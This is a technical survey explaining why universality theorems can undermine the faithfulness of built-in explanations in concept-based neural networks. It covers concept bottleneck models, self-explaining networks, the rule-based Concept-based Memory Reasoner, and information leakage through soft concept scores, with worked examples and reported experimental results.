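# Universality theorems and the faithfulness of built-in explanations

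## What built-in explanations promise and what universality theorems say

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of a bird, through many intermediate numbers that have no obvious meaning to people. Researchers who want reasons for the answer can train the network first and then apply a separate explanation method, which is called post-hoc explanation. Alternatively, they can design the network to compute its answer from intermediate numbers that stand for properties people have names for. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls networks built this way self-interpretable. It covers designs whose explanations use input features, transparent functions, prototypes, logical rules, or named concepts such as "striped" or "has whiskers".

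Built-in explanations are appealing because they come from the same computation as the answer, which seems to leave no room for error between the two. A post-hoc explainer is separate from the model and may describe it badly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise". They had in mind attention weights, the numbers by which a language network weighs the words in its input. Researchers had assumed that these weights explained the network's answers, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

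Universality theorems give another reason to doubt built-in explanations. A universality theorem proves that a class of models can represent, or approximate as closely as wanted, any function of a stated kind. Researchers have proved such theorems for several concept-based designs, and some hold whatever concepts the model has. If a model with the concepts "has whiskers" and "has a tail" could have reached any answer, it is fair to ask what those concepts contribute when it answers "cat".

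### The concept bottleneck model

Most of this work starts from a design that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes in general form. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder, $g$, takes the photograph $x$ and produces one number per concept. The label predictor, $f$, takes those numbers and produces the answer. The whole model therefore computes $f(g(x))$, and the photograph affects the answer only through the concept numbers.

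Given a picture of a northern cardinal, the encoder might output 0.97 for "red wing", 0.91 for "cone-shaped beak" and 0.04 for "white belly". In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the label predictor is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, then picks the species with the highest total. Anyone can then read off a reason for picking cardinal, namely the red wing and the cone-shaped beak.

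Koh and colleagues took their bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 pictures of 200 species, and used 112 of its yes-or-no attributes as concepts. The original annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label.

Training such a model requires examples that carry both the right label and the right concept values, and it involves two measures of error. The concept loss measures how far the encoder's numbers are from the annotated concepts, and the task loss measures how far the final answer is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

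- In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept loss alone, while the label predictor learns from the true annotations. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the encoder again learns first and alone, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's own outputs.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, where $\lambda$ is a number the designer chooses.

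Joint training approaches sequential training as $\lambda$ grows without limit, and becomes ordinary training that ignores concepts as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. On CUB, the joint model got 19.9 percent of species wrong, compared with 24.0 percent for independent training, 24.3 percent for sequential training and 17.5 percent for a standard network. All three concept models got only about 3 percent of concept values wrong. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's better score to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task. That freedom could also weaken the concepts' tie to their human meaning, and independent training removes it. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training ties concepts most strongly to their human meaning but creates a mismatch, because the label predictor learns from clean annotations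 and then has to work with the encoder's noisy predictions.

The encoder can pass concept values to the label predictor as hard concepts, which are 0 or 1, or as soft concepts, which are real numbers such as 0.83. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives logits, the unbounded scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. With hard concepts, two photographs that get the same zeros and ones must get the same answer, but 112 hard concepts allow about $5 \times 10^{33}$ patterns, far more than are needed to tell 200 species apart. The concept loss stops the encoder from using these patterns as an arbitrary code, which hard concepts alone would not do.

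### Corrections and missing concepts

A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model through an intervention, which replaces a predicted concept value with the true one and recomputes the answer. Suppose a model grading knee arthritis predicts a bone spur that the radiologist recognises as an imaging artefact. She sets that concept to zero, and the model recomputes the grade. On knee x-rays with ten concepts, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of them reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Because the edit changes only a number inside the model, a successful correction is evidence about how the model works but doesn't show what causes arthritis.

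Soft concepts are less straightforward to correct because a logit has no "true" value to copy in. For the sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues instead set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of the values seen in training. Independent models responded best to corrections, as one would expect, because their label predictors learned from true concept values. One joint x-ray model, trained with a small $\lambda$, got slightly worse when given the right concepts. Koh and colleagues concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy together are not enough to predict how well a model will respond to corrections. Researchers still dispute how much a good response proves.

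Corrections cannot supply a concept that is not on the list. A concept set is incomplete when it lacks some information that the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a reptile classifier without the concept "scales", and expresses the general condition with a quantity from information theory:

$$I(Y;X\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X,C).$$

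Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ is the input, $C$ is the set of true concept values, and $H$ measures remaining uncertainty. $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is how much information the input adds about the label once every concept is known. For a complete set of concepts, it is zero or close to it. If two equally common gull species share every listed attribute and the photograph shows which one it is, the concepts lack one bit of information about the label for those birds.

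Espinosa Zarlenga considers incompleteness the normal case, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will require. Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In these experiments, an independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly on a version of the CUB task with only 22 concepts.

Two other common test beds differ in how fully the concepts determine the label. In MNIST addition, the input is a pair of images of handwritten digits, the concepts are the two digits and the label is their sum, so the concepts determine the label completely. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". Whether these attributes are enough to determine the label depends on what the model is meant to predict.

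An incomplete concept set gives designers a reason to let extra information through. Koh and colleagues already mentioned one way to do this, a side channel that carries information from the input to the answer without passing through the named concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, observe that models with such a channel are typically universal, meaning they can learn any mapping from input to label, regardless of the concept set.

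### What the approximation theorem guarantees

Universality is an old property of neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the classical universal approximation theorem in roughly this form. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. The only requirement is that the hidden units apply a continuous function that is not a polynomial.

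A one-dimensional case shows why this is plausible. Let the target be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds $\rho$. A threshold unit outputs 0 until its input passes some breakpoint and 1 afterwards. Space the breakpoints $\varepsilon/\rho$ apart, and give each unit an output weight equal to the change in the target since the previous breakpoint. The units then add up to a staircase that follows the target and is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. With a slope of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, about a hundred units will do. (A threshold unit jumps, so it is not itself continuous, but a steep enough smooth curve does the same job.)

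This argument involves no training, because whoever writes down the weights already knows the target function and copies its values into the network. The theorem does not show how an algorithm could find those weights from examples, and it puts no limit on the network's size. The grid construction becomes impractical in many dimensions. With cells of side 0.01, ten inputs need $10^{20}$ cells. Zhao therefore distinguishes three questions, which are whether a good network exists in the class, whether training can find it, and whether it will work on new data. Universal approximation answers only the first.

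Showing that some setting of the weights does something doesn't prove that the trained model does it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that, for some standard training problems, there are networks that come close to minimising the loss, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute them with probability better than one half. These problems are specially constructed, and ordinary training often does find good networks.

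A concept model can be universal in its concepts or in its input. If its label predictor is a neural network, it can approximate any continuous function of the concept values. This is harmless, because the concepts still matter even if the model combines "red wing" and "cone-shaped beak" in ways that are hard to follow. But if the label predictor receives only hard, correct concept values, the model cannot fit every function of the input, since two gulls with the same attributes must get the same label, whatever the weights. So a proof that a concept model can fit every function of the input, whatever its concepts, implies that information beyond the concepts' plain meanings can reach the label predictor, and reading the proof shows how.

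### When a stated reason is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. To show how much the two can differ, they describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg's more worrying example is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

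A concept model's explanation can be unfaithful because the concept it names did not drive the prediction. In a minimal example described by Debot and Marra, a linear layer takes the model's concepts and one extra neuron as input. If the network encodes the class label directly in the extra neuron, the linear layer can use that neuron and give the concepts no weight. "Cat, because whiskers and a tail" would then be a false explanation of the prediction, even if every concept value is correct and every weight can be inspected.

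A reason can also fail when the concept drove the prediction but no longer matches its name. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The species-wide annotations in CUB encourage this mismatch. When every crow is labelled black-winged, including a crow whose wings are out of view, an encoder can score well by first recognising the crow and then filling in the wings. The label predictor does use the number marked "black wing", but that number now stands for something closer to "one of the species listed as black-winged".

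An error in detecting a concept is different from both. If the encoder misclassifies a brown wing as red and the label predictor relies on that value, "cardinal, because of the red wing" is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Usage varies, however. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts inaccurate detection, along with unintended information in the concept values, among the ways concept-based explanations can be unfaithful.

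How to measure faithfulness is also unsettled, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For instance, a list of important words might mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words alone would be enough to produce it, and different measures test different readings. Their analysis covers explanations that point to parts of the input, but the same problem applies to concept models, because one has to decide what a stated reason means before testing it.

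### From a theorem to a trained model

Jacovi and Goldberg also complain about a habit of refuting explanation methods by counterexample. Almost any method fails somewhere, they argue, and a user needs to know how often and how badly. A universality proof is a counterexample of an extreme kind, because it exhibits one setting of the weights, usually one that nobody would meet in practice. Before it undercuts the explanations of a model that someone has actually trained, four things must hold:

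1. The construction in the proof makes the concepts idle or meaningless. A proof that keeps them both active and true to their names is no threat.
2. The training objective permits that solution, in that a model can reach a low loss while its concepts do no honest work.
3. Training finds it, or finds something with the same effect. Only experiments on trained models can establish this.
4. The usual tests miss it. For concept models, Espinosa Zarlenga lists these as the accuracy of the labels, the accuracy of the concepts and the response to interventions.

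Debot and Marra's extra neuron shows how a model can meet some of the conditions and fail others. By construction, the model's concepts have no effect on its answer. The objective permits this because the label and every concept can be correct at once, and neither loss penalises the neuron. Whether gradient descent would reach this solution is an empirical question. Both accuracy scores would look perfect, but the usual tests would expose the problem, because correcting a concept or deliberately falsifying one would not change the answer.

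## A rule-based model that can reach any answer by choosing its rule

After training, a concept bottleneck model applies the same label predictor to every input. Some other designs use a second neural network to adapt the label predictor to each input, so "red wing" might count heavily in one photograph and hardly at all in the next. Each answer then comes with a short calculation over concepts that a person can check. The second network is the weak point because it can use the whole photograph to set up that calculation.

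### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed an early design of this kind. It generalises linear regression:

$$f(x)=\theta(x)^{\top}h(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is that concept's coefficient. In ordinary regression the coefficients are constants, but here a neural network computes them for each input. The explanation of an answer is the list of concept values with their coefficients. The concepts don't have to be named in advance. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the network learned its own concepts, and people could interpret each one by looking at the training images that activated it most. One seemed to stand for the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

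This formula can reproduce any target function $F(x)$ with a single concept, wherever $h_1(x)$ is not zero, by setting $\theta_1(x)=F(x)/h_1(x)$ and every other coefficient to zero. Suppose "diagonal stroke" has the value 0.5 in two images, and the target is 3 for one and −3 for the other. The coefficients are then 6 and −6, so the diagonal stroke seems to count strongly for the answer in one image and strongly against it in the other. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the concept doesn't help tell the images apart because it has the same value in both.

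Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw the danger. Without further constraints, they wrote, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\left\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\right\|.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and $J^h_x$ describes how the concepts respond. The product $\theta^{\top}J^h_x$ is therefore how the output would respond if the coefficients stayed fixed. By the product rule, the gradient minus this product is $\sum_i h_i\nabla_x\theta_i$, the part of the response that comes from changes in the coefficients. For the one-concept trick, this difference is $h_1\nabla_x\theta_1$, which vanishes only where the coefficient is constant, and there $F$ is a multiple of $h_1$. If the penalty were exactly zero everywhere, a small change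 to an image that did not change any concept value would not change the output either.

In training, the penalty is only one term in a sum, and the designer chooses its weight $\lambda$. On the digits, accuracy was 99.11 percent with no penalty and 98.7 percent at the strongest setting. This is a mild test, because the network learned its concepts together with the task and could shape them to fit it. On data about predicted reoffending, the penalty also made the explanations more consistent for two people whose records differed only in race.

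Of the two checks that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, only the stability check would catch the trick. To test faithfulness, they set coefficients to zero and compared the drop in predicted probability with the importance that the explanation had assigned. The one-concept model passes this check because removing its only active coefficient removes the whole output. To test stability, they divided the change in coefficients between neighbouring inputs by the change in concept values. Two similar images with equal concept values and different targets would make that ratio enormous.

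### The Concept-based Memory Reasoner

Because a self-explaining network can produce new coefficients for every input, nobody can read all of its possible calculations in advance. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, replaced the coefficients with a finite list of logical rules. Their model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), answers yes-or-no questions, and a task with several possible labels gets a separate set of rules for each label. For the question "is this an apple?", with the concepts "red" and "square", it has four parts:

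- The concept encoder estimates from the image how probable each concept is, say 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "square". In the experiments, a cut at 50 percent turned these into hard concepts, here 1 and 0.
- The rulebook holds the rules, which the model learns in training and which are the same for every image. Each rule gives each concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it is irrelevant. "Red and not square" is one possible rule for apples.
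- The rule selector is a neural network that reads the image and gives each rule a probability.
- The symbolic evaluation checks the selected rule against the concept values. The answer is yes if the rule holds and no if it fails.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a logical rule directly, so during training each rule is a vector of numbers that a small network decodes into probabilities for the three roles. After training, the most likely role for each concept becomes final. The probability of a yes is then

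$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sum_j p(s=j\mid x)\,\ell_j(c),$$

where $p(s=j\mid x)$ is the probability that the selector gives to rule $j$, and $\ell_j(c)$ is 1 if that rule holds for the concept values $c$ and 0 if it fails. Suppose the selector puts 0.8 on "red and not square" and 0.2 on "not red and not square". For a red, round object, only the rule that requires red holds, so the probability of "apple" is 0.8.

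This model is more open than the 2018 design. A person can read the whole rulebook before anyone uses the model, and can edit it. Every "yes" answer also comes with a rule whose conditions the detected concepts meet. Because the concept values are hard, the concepts can carry little extra information. But the selector takes the image as input, and its choice of rule affects the answer.

### How three rules produce every answer

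Debot and colleagues prove that CMR is universal for yes-or-no questions, whatever concepts it has. The proof uses three rules. The always-true rule treats every concept as irrelevant, the all-present rule requires every concept, and the all-absent rule requires that there be none. With "red" and "square", there are four possible patterns:

| Red | Square | Always-true | All-present | All-absent | Rule to select for yes | Rule to select for no |
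|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | holds | holds | fails | always-true | all-absent |
| 1 | 0 | holds | fails | fails | always-true | all-present |
| 0 | 1 | holds | fails | fails | always-true | all-present |
| 0 | 0 | holds | fails | holds | always-true | all-present |

Every row has a rule that holds and a rule that fails, so a selector that has already worked out the answer from the image can always output it. The concept values matter only for finding a rule that fails. Adding concepts adds rows to the table but doesn't change the argument. The theorem requires more than three rules, but the proof needs only three, so the statement should presumably say "at least three".

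Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extended the model so that rules also predict some concepts from others, and proved that this hierarchical version is universal with only two rules. They take any concept, such as "red", and use the rules "yes if red" and "yes if not red". Exactly one of these holds for any object, so the choice of rule determines the answer. The same two rules would also be enough in the original CMR.

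Corrections would affect the two versions differently, but in both, the corrected concept doesn't play the role its name suggests. Suppose the encoder wrongly detects red in a green apple, and the selector picks "yes if red", which gives the right answer. In CMR the selector normally takes only the image as input, so when a person corrects "red" to 0, the rule stays the same and the answer becomes wrong. In the hierarchical version, the selector also takes the concepts that a rule may use, so it can switch to "yes if not red" after the correction and leave the answer unchanged.

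The hierarchical version extends this freedom to the concepts, because it predicts most of them with selected rules. One rule it learned for birds predicts a black throat whenever the throat is not yellow. Debot and colleagues read this as a sign that the model has learned that the two colours exclude each other. That is a fair reading, but a white-throated bird also meets the rule's condition, so the selector has to pick a different rule to predict that bird's throat colour correctly.

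### A penalty for empty rules

In the 2024 paper, Debot and colleagues acknowledge that if a model learns the three rules in the proof, "the selector simply becomes a proxy for y", where $y$ is the label. They conclude that the interpretability of the whole model depends on the rules it learns, and they add a term to the training objective that rewards rules for resembling the examples they apply to. They call such rules prototypes, after the idea in cognitive science that people organise categories around typical members.

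For each training example whose correct answer is yes, the term multiplies one factor per concept, based on the selected rule. The factor is 1 if the rule requires the concept's true value, 0 if it requires the opposite, and 0.5 if the concept is irrelevant to the rule. A rule that describes the example completely gets a product of 1. The always-true rule gets 0.5 for every concept, so its product is 0.25 with two concepts and 1/4,096 with twelve. For a red, round apple and the concepts "red" and "square", the rule "red and not square" scores 1 and "not square" scores 0.5.

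This penalizes empty rules for yes answers but does not forbid them. When one rule has to serve examples with conflicting concept values, making those concepts irrelevant is the right solution under the objective. The always-true rule is the extreme case, and it can still improve the objective despite the penalty if it lets the model get more labels right.

The term has no effect on examples whose correct answer is no, because a rule that accurately described the concepts of such an example would hold, making the answer yes. The selector can therefore produce a no answer by choosing any rule that fails, even one that has little to do with the image. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cover only positive answers, and they leave negative ones to future work.

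The penalty also does not stop the selector from deciding between yes and no when every rule is sensible. For example, a rulebook might have two rules for apples, "red and not square" for red apples and "not red and not square" for green ones. A red apple and a tomato have the same concept values. For the apple, the selector picks the rule for red apples, which holds and scores a perfect 1. For the tomato, it picks the rule for green apples, which fails, and the penalty does not apply. Both answers are correct. "Apple, because it is red and not square" accurately describes the rule that fired, but the tomato is also red and not square, so the answers differ only because the selector chose different rules.

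The selector can give either answer whenever a concept pattern satisfies one rule in the rulebook and fails another. It has no influence when all the rules agree, as they do here for square objects, which fail both rules and so must get the answer no. A larger rulebook does not remove this freedom. With one rule for each of the four patterns of "red" and "square", the selector could answer yes by choosing the rule that matches the image exactly and no by choosing any of the other three. Such a model would be universal, and the penalty would never lower its score.

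### What trained models did with the freedom

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with bottleneck models that also used hard concepts and with networks that used no concepts. The table below shows the percentage of test examples each model answered correctly. An example with several labels counts as correct only if all of them are right. The bottleneck model in the table uses a neural network to predict labels.

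| Task | CMR | Bottleneck | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition, all digit concepts | 97.25 | 97.41 | 83.26 |
| MNIST addition, without the concepts for 0 and 1 | 94.65 | 72.51 | 83.26 |
| CelebA, three labels | 63.17 | 50.29 | 65.33 |
| Restaurant reviews | 85.14 | 83.70 | 88.67 |

With a complete set of digit concepts, the model found all the correct rules of addition in every run, such as "the sum is 3 if the first digit is 1 and the second is 2". On a related task, deciding whether a coloured digit is odd or even, it learned that colour was irrelevant. Debot and colleagues also tested a rulebook that was too small, limited to nine rules per sum. Some of the rules the model learned were then so loose that a single one covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. When they added all but one of the missing rules by hand partway through training, the loose rules became the correct ones in every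 run.

Corrections raised CMR's accuracy on the full addition task from 97.25 to 100 percent. This is weak evidence about the loophole, however, because for this task Debot and colleagues gave the selector the concept predictions instead of the general features of the images. The selector therefore had no other information about the digits that it could use to override those predictions.

Without the concepts for 0 and 1, the selector did use those general features, as the model's accuracy shows. If all ten digits are equally common, correct concept values alone would allow at most 82 percent accuracy. In 64 percent of pairs, neither digit is a 0 or a 1, and the concepts determine the sum. In another 32 percent, exactly one digit is a 0 or a 1, which leaves two equally likely sums, so a guess is right half the time. In the remaining 4 percent, both digits are 0 or 1, and the best guess, a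 sum of 1, is also right half the time. These cases contribute 64 + 16 + 2 = 82 percent. The bottleneck reached 72.51 percent, and bottlenecks with decision trees as label predictors also stayed below the limit. CMR reached 94.65 percent, so its answers must have drawn on information about 0s and 1s that did not come through the concepts.

Two of the learned rules have the same condition, that a 3 is present and no other listed digit is. One rule is for a sum of 4 and the other is for a sum of 3. Given a 1 and a 3, the model can answer 4 "because there is a 3". To choose the right rule, the selector has to recognise the 1, which appears nowhere in the explanation. If the 1 were a 0, the concept values would be identical but the right answer would be 3.

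The results on CelebA, a dataset of faces, show this more clearly. The labels were "black hair", "wavy hair" and "male", and the other attributes served as concepts. As Debot and colleagues gradually removed concepts, the accuracy of the hard bottlenecks fell steeply, while CMR's stayed high at every concept-set size. One rulebook had only the concept "5 o'clock shadow". For each label, it contained a rule that always holds, a rule that requires the shadow and a rule that requires its absence, which are exactly the three rules of the proof. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful, though with a single concept there was little else to learn.

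With twelve concepts the rules look more informative, but the selector still had much freedom. One rule for "male" requires only that the person be neither bald nor blond. Another requires all twelve attributes, including both baldness and blond hair, so it never holds for a real face. A dark-haired woman and a dark-haired man both satisfy the first rule and fail the second. The selector can pick the first rule for the man and the second for the woman, so that only he is classified as male. The stated reason will be that he is not bald and not blond.

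The restaurant reviews had twelve concepts, which recorded whether the food, service, ambience and noise were good, bad or unmentioned. For both labels, "positive" and "negative", the model learned a rule that always holds and at least one that never holds, because the rule requires the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. It also learned a rule that makes a review positive when the food is bad, the service is not good and the noise is unmentioned. The rulebook does not show how often the selector picks each rule, so the model may rarely use this one. Debot and colleagues explain that the always-true rule is there for negative reviews because the other rules could not produce a yes for every training example that needed one.

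The strength of the penalty may have played a part. A separate setting, $\beta$, controls how much the correct label counts relative to the prototype term. It was 4 for the reviews, 30 for CelebA and 0.1 for MNIST addition, where the rules were good. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

In a more direct test with six of the review concepts, Debot and colleagues gave CMR the rules that a decision tree had learned for positive reviews and prevented it from learning any of its own. CMR was more accurate than the tree, and they attribute the improvement to its selector, which the tree lacked. Neither label accuracy nor concept accuracy alone would have revealed the selector's contribution, and CMR's concept accuracy was about the same as that of competing models. Measuring label accuracy as concepts are removed does reveal it, and Debot and Marra later proposed a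 more general measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score.

### What formal verification still guarantees

Because the rulebook is finite, a computer can prove statements about every answer the model could give. The method treats the selector's choice as an unknown. For the two apple rules above, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ standing for the choice of rule, the model satisfies

$$(s_1\oplus s_2)\land\bigl(\text{apple}\Leftrightarrow(s_1\land\text{red}\land\lnot\text{square})\lor(s_2\land\lnot\text{red}\land\lnot\text{square})\bigr),$$

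where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two is true. It follows that the model never calls an object an apple when it detects "square". This holds whatever the selector does, including on images unlike any in the training data. No amount of testing on examples could establish as much, and a self-explaining network with unconstrained coefficients offers nothing similar.

Such guarantees cover only the patterns on which all the rules agree. The apple rules guarantee nothing about red objects that are not square, because either answer is possible for them. If, for every pattern, at least one rule in a rulebook holds and at least one fails, nothing linking the concepts to the label can be proved. This is true of the rulebooks for the restaurant reviews and for CelebA with one concept.

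For CelebA with twelve concepts, Debot and colleagues verified that the model never predicts wavy hair when it detects baldness, because every rule for wavy hair that could apply to a real face requires that the person not be bald. The same is true of the rules for "male", so the model never classifies a person as male when it detects baldness, even though nearly all bald people are male. Verification proves that the rules have a property, but someone still has to judge whether that property is desirable. The proof also covers only the detected concepts, so the model can still predict wavy hair for a bald person if the encoder fails to detect the baldness.

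### Fewer experts, or no selector at all

One response is to keep the neural selector but replace the rules with better options. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of fixed formulas, called experts, and the selector picks one based on the input. In one version, each expert is a linear layer like the one in Koh and colleagues' bird model. In another, a program searches for short equations built from operations that the user understands, such as addition and multiplication.

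Fixing the experts prevents the model from producing unlimited different coefficients, as the 2018 design could. De Santis and colleagues compared the weight linking "brown underparts" to the crested auklet, a seabird, in two models. In a model that computes new weights for each photograph, the values were spread continuously around zero. In a model with two fixed experts, the weight took only two values, both of which a person can inspect.

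Limiting the number of experts also limits what the selector can add. If it picks one of five experts, the same concept values can lead to at most five different outputs. This restricts a model that classifies 200 bird species, but not one that handles a yes-or-no question. Two linear experts that ignore the concepts, one always outputting yes and the other always no, would let the selector reach either answer. De Santis and colleagues prove that linear experts can approximate any continuous function if there are enough of them, and the number needed depends on the function. In their experiments with one to five experts, having more than one mattered most when concepts were missing or when the relation between concepts and label varied from input to input. They list the selector's opacity as a limitation, since nobody can see why it chose a particular expert.

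Some of the trained experts were very accurate. For images of a pendulum, the equation search recovered the exact formula for the pendulum's horizontal position. Replacing the predicted concepts with their true values brought the error almost to zero, so in this case the accuracy came from the formula itself.

The same experiments show how far practice can fall short of a universality theorem. On the full bird task and on another image task with more than 100 concepts, CMR's error was close to 100 percent, although the theorem applies there too. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the long rules, in which one wrong concept makes the whole rule fail. If 112 concepts were each right 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a rule that used all of them would hold only about 3 percent of the time. The always-true rule would have avoided this problem, but training did not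 produce a selector that used it well.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets out stricter, general conditions for a model to be interpretable to a given user. One is that any change to the input that leaves the concepts unchanged must also leave the output unchanged. The apple and the tomato break this condition because they have the same concept values but get different answers. A second condition is that the output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can follow, for example linearly. Alone, this second condition would still allow one straight line for red apples and another for green ones, with the choice depending on features outside the concepts. Together, the two conditions allow only one line, so its slope and intercept cannot vary with the input.

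Barbiero and colleagues also turn the condition on unchanged concepts into a test. For a model with a single output, they measure what share of the output's squared gradient lies outside the span of the concepts' gradients. The share is 0 when every small change in the output comes with a change in some concept, and 1 when the output is sensitive only in directions that leave the concepts unchanged. A self-explaining network whose gradient penalty was exactly zero would score 0, so training with the 2018 penalty already favoured the same condition.

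Whether models with selectors count as interpretable is unsettled, even in one researcher's work. Pietro Barbiero co-authored CMR, its hierarchical version and the mixture of experts, and his *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) counts mixtures of linear models as interpretable by construction. The Standard Interpretable Model would rule out such a mixture if its selector reads the whole input. Meeting this stricter standard limits accuracy when concepts are missing. On the addition task without 0 and 1, a model whose answer depended only on correct concept values could not exceed 82 percent. Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, and propose to shield the interpretable part of a model from a separate residual part.

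## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

In the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, extra information about the image reached the answer through the rule selector. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no selector, so the label predictor receives information about the image only through the concept values. Soft concepts restrict that information only weakly, because a number such as 0.83 can carry far more than a yes or a no. The encoder can use the extra capacity to pass along information about the label, which researchers call leakage.

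### A code inside one score

Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, and the only concept, "striped", is irrelevant to it. An encoder could score images like this:

| | Label is 1 | Label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Not striped | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A score above 0.5 counts as "striped", so concept accuracy is 100 percent. The label predictor can still recover every label by outputting yes for scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and no for 0.8 and 0.1. To a user, 0.9 and 0.8 look like two degrees of confidence about stripes.

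The code adds almost nothing to the concept loss in training. The usual concept loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ when the concept is present and its score is $p$. The loss is 0.105 for a score of 0.9 and 0.223 for 0.8, which averages 0.164 if both labels are equally common. An encoder that gave every striped image 0.85 would have a loss of 0.163. With the code, the label loss drops to nearly zero from 0.693, the loss when both labels are given a probability of 0.5.

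An encoder could bring its concept loss down to zero by scoring clearly visible stripes as 1. But scores of 0.999 and 0.998 carry the same information as 0.9 and 0.8, with an average loss of only 0.0015, and a narrower gap would reduce the loss further. So however heavily the designer weights the concept loss in joint training, some version of the code achieves a lower total loss than scores that convey only the concepts, whenever the true concepts leave the label uncertain. This is a small universality result, because with a flexible enough label predictor, one soft concept can represent any yes-or-no function of the image without any concept errors. In practice, a label predictor would need very large weights to tell 0.999 from 0.998 reliably.

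The scheme extends to the 200 species in the CUB bird photographs. All birds of a species have the same concept annotations there, so one score per species is enough. Species that have the concept get evenly spaced scores between 0.8 and 0.9, at least 0.0005 apart, and the others get scores between 0.1 and 0.2. The average concept loss stays at about 0.16. Even a linear layer can decode this. Let $t_k$ be the score that stands for species $k$, let $s$ be the score the layer receives, and let $M$ be a large constant. For each species the layer computes

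$$M(2t_k s-t_k^2)=Ms^2-M(s-t_k)^2.$$

The term $Ms^2$ is the same for every species, so the species whose score is closest to $s$ gets the highest total. $M$ may have to be as large as ten million for the right species' total to be clearly higher than its neighbours', and ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that large. With 112 concepts, though, an encoder can spread the code over many scores and use wider gaps and smaller weights.

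*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a version with two concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but the encoder scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs. A linear layer can then use the difference between the two scores to tell cats from dogs.

### What training puts into the scores

The training objective permits and even rewards such codes, but that doesn't prove that trained models contain them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested this on knee x-rays with models that had only one concept each. On the severity scale from 0 to 3, a predictor given the true value of one concept had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The joint model with all ten concepts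 reached 0.42, so one score already carried most of what the model could extract from the x-ray.

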